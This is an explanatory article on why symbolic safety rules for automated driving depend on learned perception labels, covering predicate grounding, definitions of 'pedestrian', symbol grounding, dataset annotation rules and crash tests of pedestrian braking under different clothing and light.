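# Why Symbolic Safety Rules Fail in Perception: Labels, Learned Concepts and Real-World Variation

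## How a safety rule depends on the labels it is given

A symbolic safety rule is a logical statement that connects named properties of objects in a scene to a conclusion about safety. A common example from automated driving is that there is danger if a pedestrian is in the vehicle's path. In logical notation, the rule is danger(x) if pedestrian(x) and in_path(x), where x is any object near the vehicle. Logicians call these named properties and relations predicates, and each is true or false of a given object.

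Engineers value such rules because people can read them and programs can check them, for instance by testing a robot's plan against them before the robot moves. *RepV* (2025), a work on verifying robot plans, includes a rule that the robot must send no velocity command at the step after "pedestrian" becomes true. Software interfaces for detecting objects assign each such term a value of true or false.

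A predicate's grounding is the link between the predicate and the sensor data that make it true or false. Engineers can write down the grounding for some predicates. *Grounding Vision-Language Models in Driving Semantics* (2026) includes a predicate in its vocabulary only if a fixed procedure can compute it from measurable or reconstructable evidence. Its risk predicates combine relative motion, the gap in metres and in seconds, and the braking needed to avoid a collision, with thresholds taken from a United Nations regulation. "Pedestrian" has no comparable formula, because defining it in terms of legs, arms and heads would require defining those too. Developers therefore train a neural network on example images. The classification behaviour the network acquires for the word "pedestrian" is a learned concept, and the class name it assigns to a particular detected object is a label.

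### From the sensor to the brake

*Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (Wörmann, Bogdoll et al., 2022) divides the driving task into perception, situation interpretation, planning and control. Suppose a woman steps off the kerb thirty metres ahead of an automated car. The car's cameras record her as a patch of pixels, while its radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) pick up signals reflected from her body. An object detector takes the image and outputs rectangular boxes, each with probabilities for the classes the detector has learned. Some detectors produce boxes and classes in one pass, while others first propose regions of interest and then classify them, which is slower but more accurate.

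A tracker then joins the boxes from successive images into one object with a position and a speed. Situation interpretation estimates where that object will go, and in_path(x) becomes true if its course crosses the strip of road the car is about to cover. The rule can apply only after these steps. If both predicates are true, danger(x) follows, the planner selects braking, and the control software applies the brakes.

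The label also affects how a planner predicts an object's movement, outside the rule itself. Salay and Czarnecki (2018) point out in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* that a planner can treat the next movements of a "pedestrian" as unpredictable and leave more room than it would for something that moves according to simple physics. A wrong label therefore makes the prediction wrong as well as the rule's premise, and a label that keeps changing can do this repeatedly. The software of the test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 changed its label for her several times before the impact.

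*Reinforcement Learning Enhancement Using Vector Semantic Representation and Symbolic Reasoning* (Asodia, Sharifi and Fallah, 2026) describes a system built around almost the same rule. Its version gives priority to safety if X is a vehicle, P is a pedestrian, P is on the road and P is in the centre of X's view. A network first gives every pixel of the camera image a probability for each of 28 classes. The software then groups neighbouring pedestrian pixels into one entity and uses their mean probability as the confidence that P is a pedestrian. It divides the image into three equal vertical strips and treats P as central if P's midpoint falls in the middle strip. To decide whether P is on the road, it examines a small window of the image below and beside P.

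Everything the rule can use about P comes from that one map of classes. If the network assigns the woman's pixels to another class, no P exists, and "on the road" and "in the centre" have nothing to apply to. The system calculates its confidence in the conclusion by averaging the confidence of the premises, so a pedestrian at 0.5 and three certain premises give 0.875. This average is not the probability that the conclusion is right. Asodia and colleagues ran the system in a driving simulator and used the rules to weight the reward from which a driving policy learned, so their results do not measure how well such a rule would work as a live trigger for the brakes.

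### Misses, false alarms and the conditions they depend on

A detector produces scores, but a classical rule takes a yes or a no as input. Engineers therefore set a detection threshold, the score above which the system treats a detection as real. With a threshold of 0.5, the system applies the rule as if a woman who scores 0.45 were not there.

The miss rate is the share of real objects of a class that the detector fails to report. A false alarm is a report of a pedestrian where there is none. For a given detector, lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms, which can be dangerous because a car that brakes hard for a shadow may be hit from behind.

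A miss rate means little without the conditions in which it was measured. A rate from dry streets at noon, for example, gives no assurance about a wet street at night. The operational design domain is the stated set of road, speed, weather and light conditions in which a system is meant to work. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) derives the requirements on perception from this domain. For each driving situation, the requirements state which facts the system must perceive, at what range, how quickly and with how much uncertainty. Under this framework, the specification for pedestrian detection should list features such as illumination, occlusion (when something in front hides part of a person), clothing and the density of foot traffic.

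### Valid reasoning from a false premise

An argument is valid if its conclusion is true whenever its premises are true. A program can check validity without any information about the world, which is the method's strength, but the check can't detect a false premise. If the detector labels the woman a post, pedestrian(x) evaluates to false and the rule does not fire, even though every step of the reasoning is correct.

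Some invented but generous figures illustrate the size of the problem. Suppose that the detector labels 95% of pedestrians correctly, that the system gets 98% of its path judgements right, and that the two kinds of error are independent. The rule then fires in 0.95 × 0.98, or about 93%, of the cases in which it should, and fails to fire in roughly one dangerous case out of fourteen. The assumption of independence hardly matters, because the figure can only range from 93%, if the two errors never occur in the same case, to 95%, if every path error involves a pedestrian whom the detector has already mislabelled. The number of premises matters more. A rule with five premises, each right 98% of the time and independent of the rest, fires in only 90% of the cases in which it should.

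Independence does matter across successive images of the same person. The dark coat or parked van that made the detector miss someone in one image is usually still there in the next, so a person missed once is much more likely than average to be missed again. If the failures were independent, three in a row would occur about once in 3,000 cases, and tracking would nearly eliminate the problem.

The rule danger(x) if pedestrian(x) and in_path(x) implies nothing about objects that fail its premises, including whether they are harmless, but a moving car still has to act. Many reasoning programs, including the one Asodia and colleagues use, rely on negation as failure, which means they treat whatever they cannot prove as false. Their system also asserts that a crosswalk is clear when it finds no pedestrians there. Because "clear" is a premise of the rules that favour speed, a missed pedestrian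 becomes a reason to keep driving. *RepV* likewise includes a rule that sets the robot moving once it observes no pedestrian, car or red light.

### Four kinds of failure

A **wrong label** occurs when the system has a name for an object's class, but the detector assigns the object to another class or misses it. The usual cause is natural variation in clothing, pose, scale, lighting or occlusion, which leaves the correct label unchanged. Wörmann and colleagues report that partly hidden pedestrians remain difficult for detectors and that training images may contain too few viewpoints and styles of dress. In a deliberate attack, someone designs the change to cause the error. Gilpin and Ilievski's *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning in the Traffic Domain* mentions a few pieces of tape that make a perception system read a stop sign as a 45 mph sign.

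Some objects belong to no class that the developers provided. Gilpin and Ilievski imagine a car on a country road that meets a fallen branch, which was absent from its training. The car drives over the branch and gets it stuck in the undercarriage. Better recognition of pedestrians would not help here, and more labels would help only up to a point, because developers must also decide which rule applies to each one. Gilpin and Ilievski ask, for example, whether a family of geese needs its own rule or falls under "animal crossing the street". Salay and Czarnecki suggest adding a simpler, hand-programmed classifier that runs beside the learned one and only separates objects from non-objects. That may be enough for avoiding an obstacle, but it doesn't help the planner predict how the obstacle will move.

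A safety rule can fail even when its labels are correct, if the relation it checks does not capture the danger. *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) includes an example specification that initially inferred that a pedestrian intends to cross if they are near a pedestrian crossing. The inference worked in a test scenario where the pedestrian stood in the zone next to the crossing. In another scenario, the pedestrian stood on the sidewalk between the crossing and the approaching car. This did not count as "near the crossing" under the specification's definition, so no intention to cross was inferred, and a perfect detector would not have changed that. The paper uses this result to criticise translating traffic rules directly into logic, which leaves out assumptions that depend on context.

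A network can learn a concept that differs from its name even though the rule that uses it gives correct conclusions on the available data. A predicate called "pedestrian" might respond only to people on striped crossings, and a test set with few people elsewhere would not reveal the error. The risk is greatest when training checks conclusions more than concepts. *Neuro-Symbolic Predicate Learning for Semantic Safe Robot Control* (2026) takes the safety rules as given and trains a network to turn raw images into degrees of truth for the predicates. The network can learn from labels that record only whether a scene satisfies each rule, or from partial labels for the predicates themselves. According to the paper, the resulting predicates remain interpretable and reusable. But rule-level labels reward any set of concepts that gives the correct results for the rules, so that claim needs a separate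 test for each predicate.

### Hand-written rules and why they were brittle

Before they used learned labels, researchers spent much of the history of computer vision trying to write down what objects look like. Mundy's *Object Recognition in the Geometric Era* describes the "blocks world" that dominated vision research for more than a decade. Its scenes contained only flat-faced solids on a plain background, for which the mathematics of projection is exact. Researchers planned to solve this simple world completely and then move on to harder ones. They abandoned this plan when they saw that their recognition strategies relied on too many assumptions that real scenes would not satisfy. The blocks world left out curved surfaces, moving and jointed bodies, foliage and unknown objects in the foreground. ACRONYM, a later system by Rodney Brooks, modelled curved parts and could in effect prove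 theorems about whether a permitted arrangement of parts was present. American defence and intelligence agencies set up a project to spot submarines in aerial photographs with it, but the work was classified and Mundy could not establish how well it performed.

Expert systems, programs meant to hold a specialist's knowledge of one field, had similar problems even without cameras. Many were built from production rules, each of which pairs a pattern to match with an action to perform. One such program, MYCIN, gave advice on bacterial infections and scored on a par with experts when used as intended. McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, nonetheless called such programs brittle because they are hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and usually do not detect when a case is beyond their limits. When given the name of a newly discovered bacterium, MYCIN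 returned "unrecognized response" because it had no label for it. When told that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, it recommended only two weeks of the antibiotic tetracycline. The label was correct and the drug would presumably have killed the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died of cholera long before then.

Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, also used "brittleness" for failure on problems that the builders had not foreseen. They identified the amount of labour needed to enter knowledge by hand as another problem, and remarked that working from a detailed specification had proven of little use in artificial intelligence. They proposed building, still by hand, a far larger store of everyday knowledge that a program could fall back on.

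In vision, the difficulty was the variety within each class. Draper, Hanson and Riseman (1996), in *Knowledge-Directed Vision*, reviewed systems that stored, for every kind of object, the features its members share and how far each feature may vary. Houses differ in shape, size and colour, and splitting them into subclasses of fixed shape may end with a subclass for every home. Trees need different features, so a method for recognising houses is useless for them. Developers who wrote the knowledge as production rules found it hard to stop new rules from interfering with old ones. SPAM, a system for reading aerial images of airports, had to divide its rules into five processing phases. In his thesis, Draper added that hand-engineering was not worthwhile for many real applications and that a change of domain often meant rebuilding the system from scratch. His alternative was a program that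 learned its recognition strategies.

Draper and colleagues blamed the immature image processing of the time and the lack of a sound method for deciding which procedure to run when, and they expected knowledge-directed vision to revive, so this history does not prove that rules cannot describe objects. But they also wrote that many common classes cannot be defined precisely, and better edge detection does not remove that obstacle. According to lecture slides from the University of Illinois, the field turned to statistical models based on appearance in the 1990s and to deep learning in the 2010s.

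Training from examples let developers build components without the definition they had been unable to write, but it left safety engineers with no definition to check those components against. Salay and Czarnecki argue that a training set cannot replace a specification, because a specification constrains every case of a given kind, while a training set covers finitely many cases and may not even be representative. They also estimate that about half of the verification and testing methods recommended by ISO 26262, the main standard for functional safety in road vehicles, do not apply to a component without a specification, even if engineers can read its inner workings.

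## What counts as a pedestrian

A specification for pedestrian detection must first define "pedestrian". The usual dictionary definition, "a person going on foot", excludes some people a car must avoid, such as a wheelchair user on a crossing or a man who has fallen in the road. Applying the definition also requires knowing whether something is a person, which no sensor measures.

*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) lists what engineers would have to add to the requirement "detect a pedestrian in the road". They would need to define which characteristics make something a pedestrian, at what distance and level of occlusion the system must detect one, and how many wrong classifications in a row it can tolerate before the car does something unsafe. Distance, occlusion and the number of errors are quantities, so engineers can choose values and test against them, but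 the characteristics are harder to define. Czarnecki and Salay propose a "concept specification" that would list the facts perception must supply about a pedestrian, such as pose, extent, movement and activity. This would help engineers plan tests, but they would already have to know which objects are pedestrians.

### Two conditions and five cases

Salay and Czarnecki treat a pedestrian classifier as a function that takes a camera image and returns "yes" or "no". A sufficient condition guarantees a "yes", so anything that meets it is a pedestrian. A necessary condition is one that every pedestrian meets. A complete definition would be both. They give one example of each kind:

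- Ped1, a sufficient condition: the object is a standing figure with a head, a torso, both arms and both legs, all joined in the right way.
- Ped2, a necessary condition: the object is less than 8 feet (about 2.4 metres) tall.

Five cases show how far these conditions go.

| Case | Meets Ped1? | Meets Ped2? | Is it a pedestrian for the car's purposes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheelchair user | No, because she is seated | Yes | Yes |
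| Standing person with one arm | No | Yes | Yes |
| Person whose lower half is behind a parked car | No, because the image shows no legs | Yes | Yes |
| Full-length mannequin standing in a shop window | Yes | Yes | No |
| Life-size poster of a standing person | Yes, in a camera image | Yes | No |

The three real people do not meet Ped1, but this does not make Ped1 wrong, because a pedestrian can fail a sufficient condition. Salay and Czarnecki use very similar examples to show that Ped1 is not necessary. The mannequin and the poster are a more serious problem because they do meet Ped1, which is supposed to guarantee that an object is a pedestrian. Salay and Czarnecki claim only that their conditions hold "with high likelihood", but a proof that uses Ped1 as a premise has the same exceptions.

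Ped2 is true in all five cases, so it cannot separate the people from the imitations. It would rule out a giant figure on a billboard if the system could measure height. A single camera image is not enough to determine height, because a small figure nearby and a large one far away can cover the same pixels. Anything under 8 feet that fails Ped1 remains undecided, including wheelchair users, dogs and litter bins.

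Salay and Czarnecki suggest that context could supply further constraints. A pedestrian must be within some distance of the road, for example, and cannot be in a shop window, where the figure may be a mannequin. But someone walking past the shop appears against the same window in the camera image. The system would also need a definition of "shop window" to recognise one, and a way to tell which side of the glass the figure is on.

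### Why defining the parts does not help

In first-order logic, which combines predicates with "and", "there exists" and similar terms, Salay and Czarnecki write Ped1 as follows:

Ped1(I) ≡ Object(I) ∧ ∃ l, l′, t, a, a′, h ∈ I · Leg(l) ∧ Leg(l′) ∧ Torso(t) ∧ Arm(a) ∧ Arm(a′) ∧ Head(h) ∧ Connected(l, l′, t, a, a′) ∧ l ≠ l′ ∧ a ≠ a′

In words, the image I shows an object, and it contains two different legs, a torso, two different arms and a head, with the limbs and torso connected. The formula is weaker than the English sentence because it has no term for standing and Connected does not include the head. A wheelchair user with four visible limbs therefore satisfies the formula but not the sentence, as would a picture of a body with its head lying beside it. Adding h to Connected and a predicate Standing(I) to the formula would fix both problems, but "standing" is another term without a definition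 in pixels.

To check the formula against an image, a program must find pixels for which Leg(l) is true. A leg may be in jeans or under a long skirt, bent at the knee, or pointing straight at the camera. Defining it as a thigh, knee, shin and foot produces four terms that are just as hard to match to pixels. An engineer could define those parts in terms of edges and patches of colour, which a program can measure, but would then have to describe every arrangement of edges that a leg can produce. The builders of knowledge-directed vision systems never completed that task for houses or trees. Salay and Czarnecki call this a grounding problem, because Ped1 replaces one concept that nobody can fully specify with four more.

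The name comes from cognitive science. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asked how the symbols in a formal system could have a meaning independent of the one human readers give them. He compared the problem to learning Chinese from a Chinese-only dictionary, where every entry leads to more Chinese characters. Someone who already speaks another language might eventually decipher them, as cryptologists do with ancient scripts, but someone learning Chinese as a first language could not. Ped1 is like an entry in this dictionary.

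Harnad proposed connecting a basic set of names directly to sensory data and building other names from those. In his example, someone who can identify horses and stripes can recognise a zebra on first sight from the description "horse & stripes". His scheme uses two kinds of internal representation. An iconic representation is an analogue copy of what reaches the senses, which is enough to judge how alike two things look. A categorical representation keeps only the features that reliably separate members of a category from things that could be confused with them. People must learn most of these features from experience, and he suggested neural networks as a way to learn them.

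Definitions by parts can therefore work once the parts are linked to sensory data. Networks that identified legs, arms, torsos and heads would link Ped1 to that data. The regress would then end in trained networks, which need examples just as a network trained on whole pedestrians does.

Harnad qualified his argument in two ways that matter for cars. He wrote that a network learns to sort the confusable alternatives it has encountered, and that it resolves the confusion only provisionally. A network that has learned to tell people from trees and lampposts may have no features that separate people from mannequins. He also noted that grounding is strictly a problem for models of the mind, because a machine that performs well doesn't need symbols with intrinsic meaning. A car can brake without understanding the word "pedestrian", but it needs a reliable connection between the word and the people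 in front of it. Harnad thought that work on grounding might improve performance, especially in robotics and machine vision.

### Whether the category has a boundary

The regress concerns definitions in sensor terms, but some philosophers and psychologists suspect that many ordinary words have no defining set of features in any terms. Ludwig Wittgenstein's best-known example is the word "game". In a passage quoted in Dallas Baptist University's *Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations*, he wrote of "a complicated network of similarities overlapping and criss-crossing". He said the concept has blurred edges but did not consider this a weakness, since people can explain the word well enough by giving examples.

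In *Family Resemblances*, Rosch and Mervis (1975) ran six experiments to test the related hypothesis that the most typical members of a category share the most attributes with its other members and the fewest with members of other categories. In two of the experiments, participants listed the attributes of items whose typicality other people had already rated. The items rated most typical tended to share the most attributes with other members of their category. The paper offers this overlap as an alternative to defining a category by critical features.

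*Natural categories* (1978) measured how consistently people draw category boundaries. In two sessions, thirty students decided whether each of 540 items belonged to a named category. They agreed that a chair is furniture and that a cucumber is not. For items in between, such as bookends, they disagreed with one another and often changed their own answers between sessions. The study concluded that natural categories have no clear boundaries.

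These findings apply to pedestrians only by analogy, because the studies dealt with categories such as furniture and fruit. They suggest that people who label images will agree that an adult walking along a pavement is a pedestrian and disagree more about someone on a kick scooter. They do not justify using typicality to measure how much care a car should take. A wheelchair user may be an unusual example of a pedestrian, but the car must avoid her as reliably as it avoids anyone else.

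In 1945, the philosopher Friedrich Waismann raised a different difficulty, which he called open texture. *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) defines a predicate as having open texture if there could be an object for which neither the established use of the word nor the facts determine whether the word applies to it. Waismann imagined a cat that grew to a gigantic size or came back from the dead, and asked whether it would still be a cat. He distinguished this from vagueness. People can make a vague word such as "tall" more precise by adopting a cut-off, for instance 1.835 metres, but they can't remove open texture this way because they don't know in advance where the gaps will appear. A definition of "pedestrian" written before anyone rode a powered skateboard along a pavement might not settle whether the rider is a pedestrian.

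Open texture is less of an obstacle for engineers than it may seem. Shapiro and Roberts point out that when an unexpected case turns up, people can decide how to classify it, let the word have more than one use, or coin a new term. They also argue that classification depends on its purpose, so a cook groups tomatoes with lettuce while a biologist groups them with oranges. An engineer concerned with collisions could stipulate that a pedestrian is any living human being who is not inside a motor vehicle. All five cases in the table can be classified correctly using this definition. But the definition is not enough for a program to classify an image, because there is no formula for "living human being" in terms of pixels.

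Deciding what the word "pedestrian" covers is therefore a separate problem from detecting pedestrians. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* criticises Waismann for not separating questions about meaning clearly enough from questions about knowledge. The woman behind the parked car is a pedestrian under any sensible definition, so the only difficulty is seeing her, and a better camera could help with that. The skateboarder may be in plain view, but the engineers still have to decide which class he belongs to.

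### The argument premise by premise

The case against defining "pedestrian" by rules can be written as a short argument:

1. To apply a rule about pedestrians, a system must recognise them from sensor data.
2. No complete definition of "pedestrian" in terms of sensor data exists.
3. Without a complete definition, the system must rely on examples to recognise pedestrians.
4. A rule about pedestrians therefore depends on examples.

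Premise 1 is true of any rule that contains the word "pedestrian", but engineers can sometimes choose a rule that doesn't. Salay and Czarnecki propose that, before development begins, engineers check whether they can completely specify a safety requirement. If they can, they should program it instead of using machine learning. "Detect all pedestrians within 10 metres" fails this check, but "Detect obstacles within 10 metres" passes because lidar, radar and conventional signal processing can do the job. Detecting every obstacle includes detecting every pedestrian, so the broader requirement is enough for avoiding collisions, except when the car can't avoid both of two obstacles and has to know which one is a person. It may also make the car stop for harmless objects, such as a cardboard box.

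The evidence for premise 2 is strong but does not prove it. Ped1's failure is evidence against one definition, and the history of hand-written vision systems is evidence against many more. Salay and Czarnecki say only that there is evidence that people's categories can be partly specified by rules and also need examples. This is enough for the argument, because a safety engineer has to work with the definitions that exist now.

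Premise 3 is true only if "rely on examples" allows for other sources of knowledge. Engineers can write down part of what they know about pedestrians and have a network learn the rest. The conclusion still follows, but the dependence on examples becomes a matter of degree, and reducing it is a practical goal.

### Part models and partial specifications

One way to reduce it is to describe people in a form closer to images than logic is. Salay and Czarnecki suggest a wire-frame model of the body, which captures the intuition behind Ped1 and which a program can compare with pixels. The Deformable Part Model, which researchers have used to detect pedestrians in this way, has templates for the whole object and for its parts, and subtracts a penalty when a part is far from its expected position. Because the model adds up the template scores, a missing arm lowers the total without necessarily ruling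 the person out, whereas a single false term makes the whole logical version of Ped1 false.

Developers train a Deformable Part Model partly from examples, but Salay and Czarnecki still count it as a specification language because people can interpret it. In their view, a specification must describe a large set of cases, have a formally defined meaning, let a person understand the limits of the set, and let a program draw inferences from it. But a model of body parts does little to distinguish a mannequin from a person, because both have the same parts in the same arrangement.

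A partial specification is a formal constraint that every input and output of a function must satisfy, but that does not fix the output for every input. It must permit at least one output for each legal input and may permit several, whereas a complete specification permits exactly one. Salay and Czarnecki express a partial specification as a precondition and a postcondition. For a classifier F and every image I, if I meets the precondition, then I and the output F(I) together must meet the postcondition. Ped1 requires "yes" for some images and Ped2 requires "no" for others, and either answer is allowed for the rest.

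Other kinds of knowledge can add constraints. An engineer may require the answer to stay the same when a figure moves sideways in the image or when snow is falling. The known distribution of people's heights can reveal a training set with too few children, though it can't show that a particular detection is wrong. Salay and Czarnecki propose that engineers write the strongest partial specification they can for each safety requirement and a separate specification for the training and test data. Engineers could then use the constraints to generate examples, guide training, test the finished network and monitor it on the road.

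A monitor based on Ped2 would report an error whenever the detector found a pedestrian more than 8 feet tall, so it would catch the giant figure on the billboard. It might also reject a tall man with a child on his shoulders if the detector drew one box around both of them. It would miss many serious errors, because a partial specification rules out only some of them. For example, a detector that labels a wheelchair user as a litter bin violates neither Ped1 nor Ped2.

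### The 8-foot fallback and its false alarms

Salay and Czarnecki also describe a more cautious use of Ped2. The trained detector classifies objects as usual, but when it reports a pedestrian with low confidence, a simple programmed rule treats the object as a pedestrian if it is less than 8 feet tall. The planner then gives the object the same extra room as any pedestrian. Engineers call this a simplex architecture, in which a simple and conservative component takes over when a more capable one is unreliable.

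The rule produces many false alarms because most objects beside a road are less than 8 feet tall. Suppose, as an invented example, that a car passes 1,000 objects, of which 40 are pedestrians, 800 are other things under 8 feet and 160 are taller. If the car applies the rule to everything, it labels 840 objects as pedestrians, and only 40 of them (about 5%) are. Now suppose it applies the rule only to 50 doubtful detections, made up of 4 pedestrians, 40 other things under 8 feet and 6 taller ones. It then labels 44 objects as pedestrians, of which 4 are, so the false alarms fall from 800 to 40. Salay and Czarnecki accept that using the rule for all objects would be unrealistic, but they argue that it at least excludes the tall objects among doubtful detections.

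The fallback runs only when the detector's confidence is low, which makes it practical but limits its protection. If the detector classifies a wheelchair user as a litter bin with high confidence, the fallback never runs. It helps only if the detector's confidence is low when it is likely to be wrong, and an unfamiliar kind of pedestrian may not produce low confidence.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) sets out the safety case for SMIRK, an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians. It requires SMIRK to identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios when its radar tracker calculates a collision less than four seconds away. The developers checked this threshold against braking distances at different speeds. SMIRK must also reject false positive inputs that do not resemble its training data, to prevent "ghost braking", which is braking when nobody is there.

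This second requirement conflicts with the 8-foot rule. Salay and Czarnecki treat a doubtful object as a pedestrian in case it is one, while SMIRK's designers use unfamiliarity as a reason to reject a detection. An unfamiliar input may be a shadow or a person of a kind missing from the training images. Unfamiliarity alone doesn't distinguish the two, so engineers have to decide which error they would rather risk at a given speed and distance.

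### How annotation rules define the word

Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues observe in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) that data essentially determine the behaviour of a machine learning component, as instructions do for conventional software. For a pedestrian detector, the data include labels that people have added to images. The written rules those people follow therefore largely determine what counts as a pedestrian, and these rules differ between datasets.

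Annotators for Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes from mostly German cities, label each human by how they would move one metre. Someone who would walk is a "person", even if they are sitting on a bench, and someone who would use a device is a "rider". Riders include cyclists, skateboarders and wheelchair users. KITTI, an older dataset recorded in and around Karlsruhe, has separate classes for pedestrians, seated people and cyclists. The nuScenes dataset, from Boston and Singapore, includes the cyclist in the bicycle's box. It has a category for people in wheelchairs, but its standard detection test excludes them from the class "pedestrian".

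The rules for partly hidden people also differ. Cityscapes annotators outline the pixels they can see. KITTI annotators grade how much of each object is hidden, and nuScenes records the visible share in bands, the lowest of which covers 0 to 40%.

An engineer who connects pedestrian(x) to one of these labels also adopts its annotation rules. With Cityscapes labels, a rule that mentions only "person" does not cover a wheelchair user whom the detector has correctly labelled "rider", so the engineer would have to write "person or rider". With nuScenes, a detector can score perfectly on pedestrians without detecting any wheelchair users. Salay and Czarnecki's proposed dataset specification would address this by requiring better coverage of inputs that carry more risk, but engineers would first have to name wheelchair users as a group that the data must include.

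## Recognising people in different clothing and light

Engineers can list wheelchair users in a dataset specification, but they can't list everything people might wear, so a detector has to recognise people in clothes and light that nobody specified. Two American organisations have tested whether cars on sale do this by driving them towards a mannequin in different outfits, mostly at night. The results depend on every step from the sensor to the brake, unlike a score on a set of images.

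### What clothing and light do to an image

A camera image is a grid of numbers, each recording how much light reached one point on the sensor. In a common format, the numbers run from 0 for black to 255 for white. Contrast is the difference between the numbers for a person and those for the background. Suppose a black coat gives values of about 15 and the unlit road behind it gives 12, while random noise shifts each value by up to 5 in either direction. The edge of the coat is then very hard to find. By day, the same coat might give 40 against a road at 120.

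A pedestrian's appearance depends on the direction of the light as well as the amount. A lamp behind a pedestrian produces a dark shape on a bright background, and a lamp in front produces a bright shape on a dark background. White clothing increases the contrast when the lamp is in front and may reduce it when the lamp is behind.

Retroreflective material, used for the silvery strips on safety vests, sends light back towards its source instead of scattering it, so it looks very bright to a driver or camera close to the headlights. A pixel that has reached 255 is saturated and can't register any more light. If the camera shortens its exposure to compensate, the rest of the body becomes darker, and the image may show bright bars separated by black gaps instead of a continuous human outline. Drivers cope well because strips on the wrists, ankles and other joints show how a person moves, but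 a detector that processes one image at a time has no information about movement.

Radar and lidar emit their own signals, so darkness affects them much less than cameras. The colour of a coat does not affect radar, but radar measures shape poorly. Some systems, including SMIRK, therefore use radar to find an object and a camera to classify it, so they still depend on the camera image. Lidar measures shape much better, although black fabric can return too little light at long range and a retroreflective strip can overload the receiver.

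Researchers are also trying other sensors. *Pedestrian Detection Using Multispectral Images and a Deep Neural Network* uses images from more than one band of the spectrum to find people in the dark. A 2026 track experiment, *From Light Pulses to Selective Enhancement*, combines pulsed headlights with an event camera, whose pixels record changes in brightness instead of complete images. The experiment measures detection at reduced speeds, so it does not show whether a car would stop in time.

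### The IIHS clothing tests

Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, tested the 2023 Honda CR-V, Mazda CX-5 and Subaru Forester, all small SUVs. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation that American insurers fund, supported the work. Each car approached a crosswalk at 40 km/h while an adult mannequin crossed from the near or far side of the road. Without braking, a point a quarter of the way across the car's front would have hit the mannequin.

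The mannequin wore white clothes, black clothes, black clothes with a retroreflective running jacket, or black clothes with 3-centimetre retroreflective strips on the limbs and joints. The light at the crosswalk averaged 0, 10 or 20 lux. Lux measures the light falling on a surface, and the US Federal Highway Administration recommends 20 lux at crosswalks. Kidd and Spivey tested all 24 combinations of two directions, four outfits and three light levels with low-beam headlights. They also tested two combinations with high beams, with the mannequin in black and no street lighting. They ran each combination up to three times and stopped early if two runs in a row gave a clear result.

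The cars hit the mannequin in 59% of the 167 trials. The Honda hit it in 84% of its 55 trials, the Mazda in 88% of 59, and the Subaru in one of 53 (2%). The table shows the average speed reduction before impact for the Honda and the Mazda on low beams (IIHS, *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors*, 2025). A value of 0% means the car did not slow at all, and anything below 100% means it hit the mannequin in at least one run.

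| Car and street lighting | Black clothes | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White clothes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V, none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V, 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Honda CR-V, 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda CX-5, none | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda CX-5, 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| Mazda CX-5, 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |

Neither car slowed at all for a mannequin wearing reflective strips. Without street lighting, the Mazda reduced its speed by 30% for a mannequin in plain black, which roughly halves the energy of the impact, but it did not slow when strips were added to the same clothes. At 20 lux, the Honda slowed by 39% for plain black and by 0% with strips. Strips that help drivers recognise a person therefore seem to have made both systems respond worse.

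Kidd and Spivey suggest that the systems may have registered "a segmented form rather than a complete human form". They did not test this explanation, and saturated pixels or a shortage of similar outfits in the training data could have had the same effect. A collision also does not show which part of the system failed, since the detector may have missed the mannequin or the braking software may have received a label with too little confidence to act on.

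The other outfits don't fall into any consistent order of visibility. At 10 lux, the Honda responded best to white, while at 20 lux the Mazda responded much better to black than to white. High beams raised the response to black clothes on an unlit road from 0% to 40% for the Honda and from 30% to 68% for the Mazda. Kidd and Spivey report no evidence that additional street lighting made any system worse, but this is hard to reconcile with the Honda's fall from 95% to 62% for white clothes. Each figure averages only about four runs, so the fall may be due to chance. If it is real, engineers can't predict the combined effect of lighting and clothing by testing each separately. An operational design domain that lists the two as separate features would not reveal this interaction.

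The study tested three cars with one mannequin. It used no inferential statistics because the sample was small and the cars differed so much, and it can't establish how common these failures are. But the Subaru, a car on sale in 2023, stopped for nearly every combination of outfit and light, so the other two cars' failures are not inherent in the task. All three cars had cameras and two also had radar, so at least one of the cars that performed badly had radar.

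The researchers did not measure needless braking, so the trials can't rule out that the Subaru avoids misses by using a low detection threshold, which would also cause more false alarms.

### AAA's tests of newer cars

A second set of tests used the kind of clothing that road workers wear. The American Automobile Association (AAA) report *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) covers a 2024 Honda Accord and a 2025 Toyota Camry, Chevrolet Malibu and Tesla Model 3. AAA had tested earlier versions of all four models in 2019. In both years, the cars drove at 40 km/h towards an adult mannequin crossing at a right angle, with low beams and no street lighting at night. In 2025, AAA repeated the test with the mannequin wearing a fluorescent shirt and trousers with retroreflective material, which meet the American standard for Class 3 high-visibility clothing.

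The table shows in how many night runs each car avoided the mannequin.

| Car | 2019, standard clothes | 2025, standard clothes | 2025, high-visibility clothes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord | 0 of 4 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Toyota Camry | 0 of 4 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu | 0 of 4 | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Tesla Model 3 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| All four | 0 of 16 | 12 of 20 | 13 of 20 |

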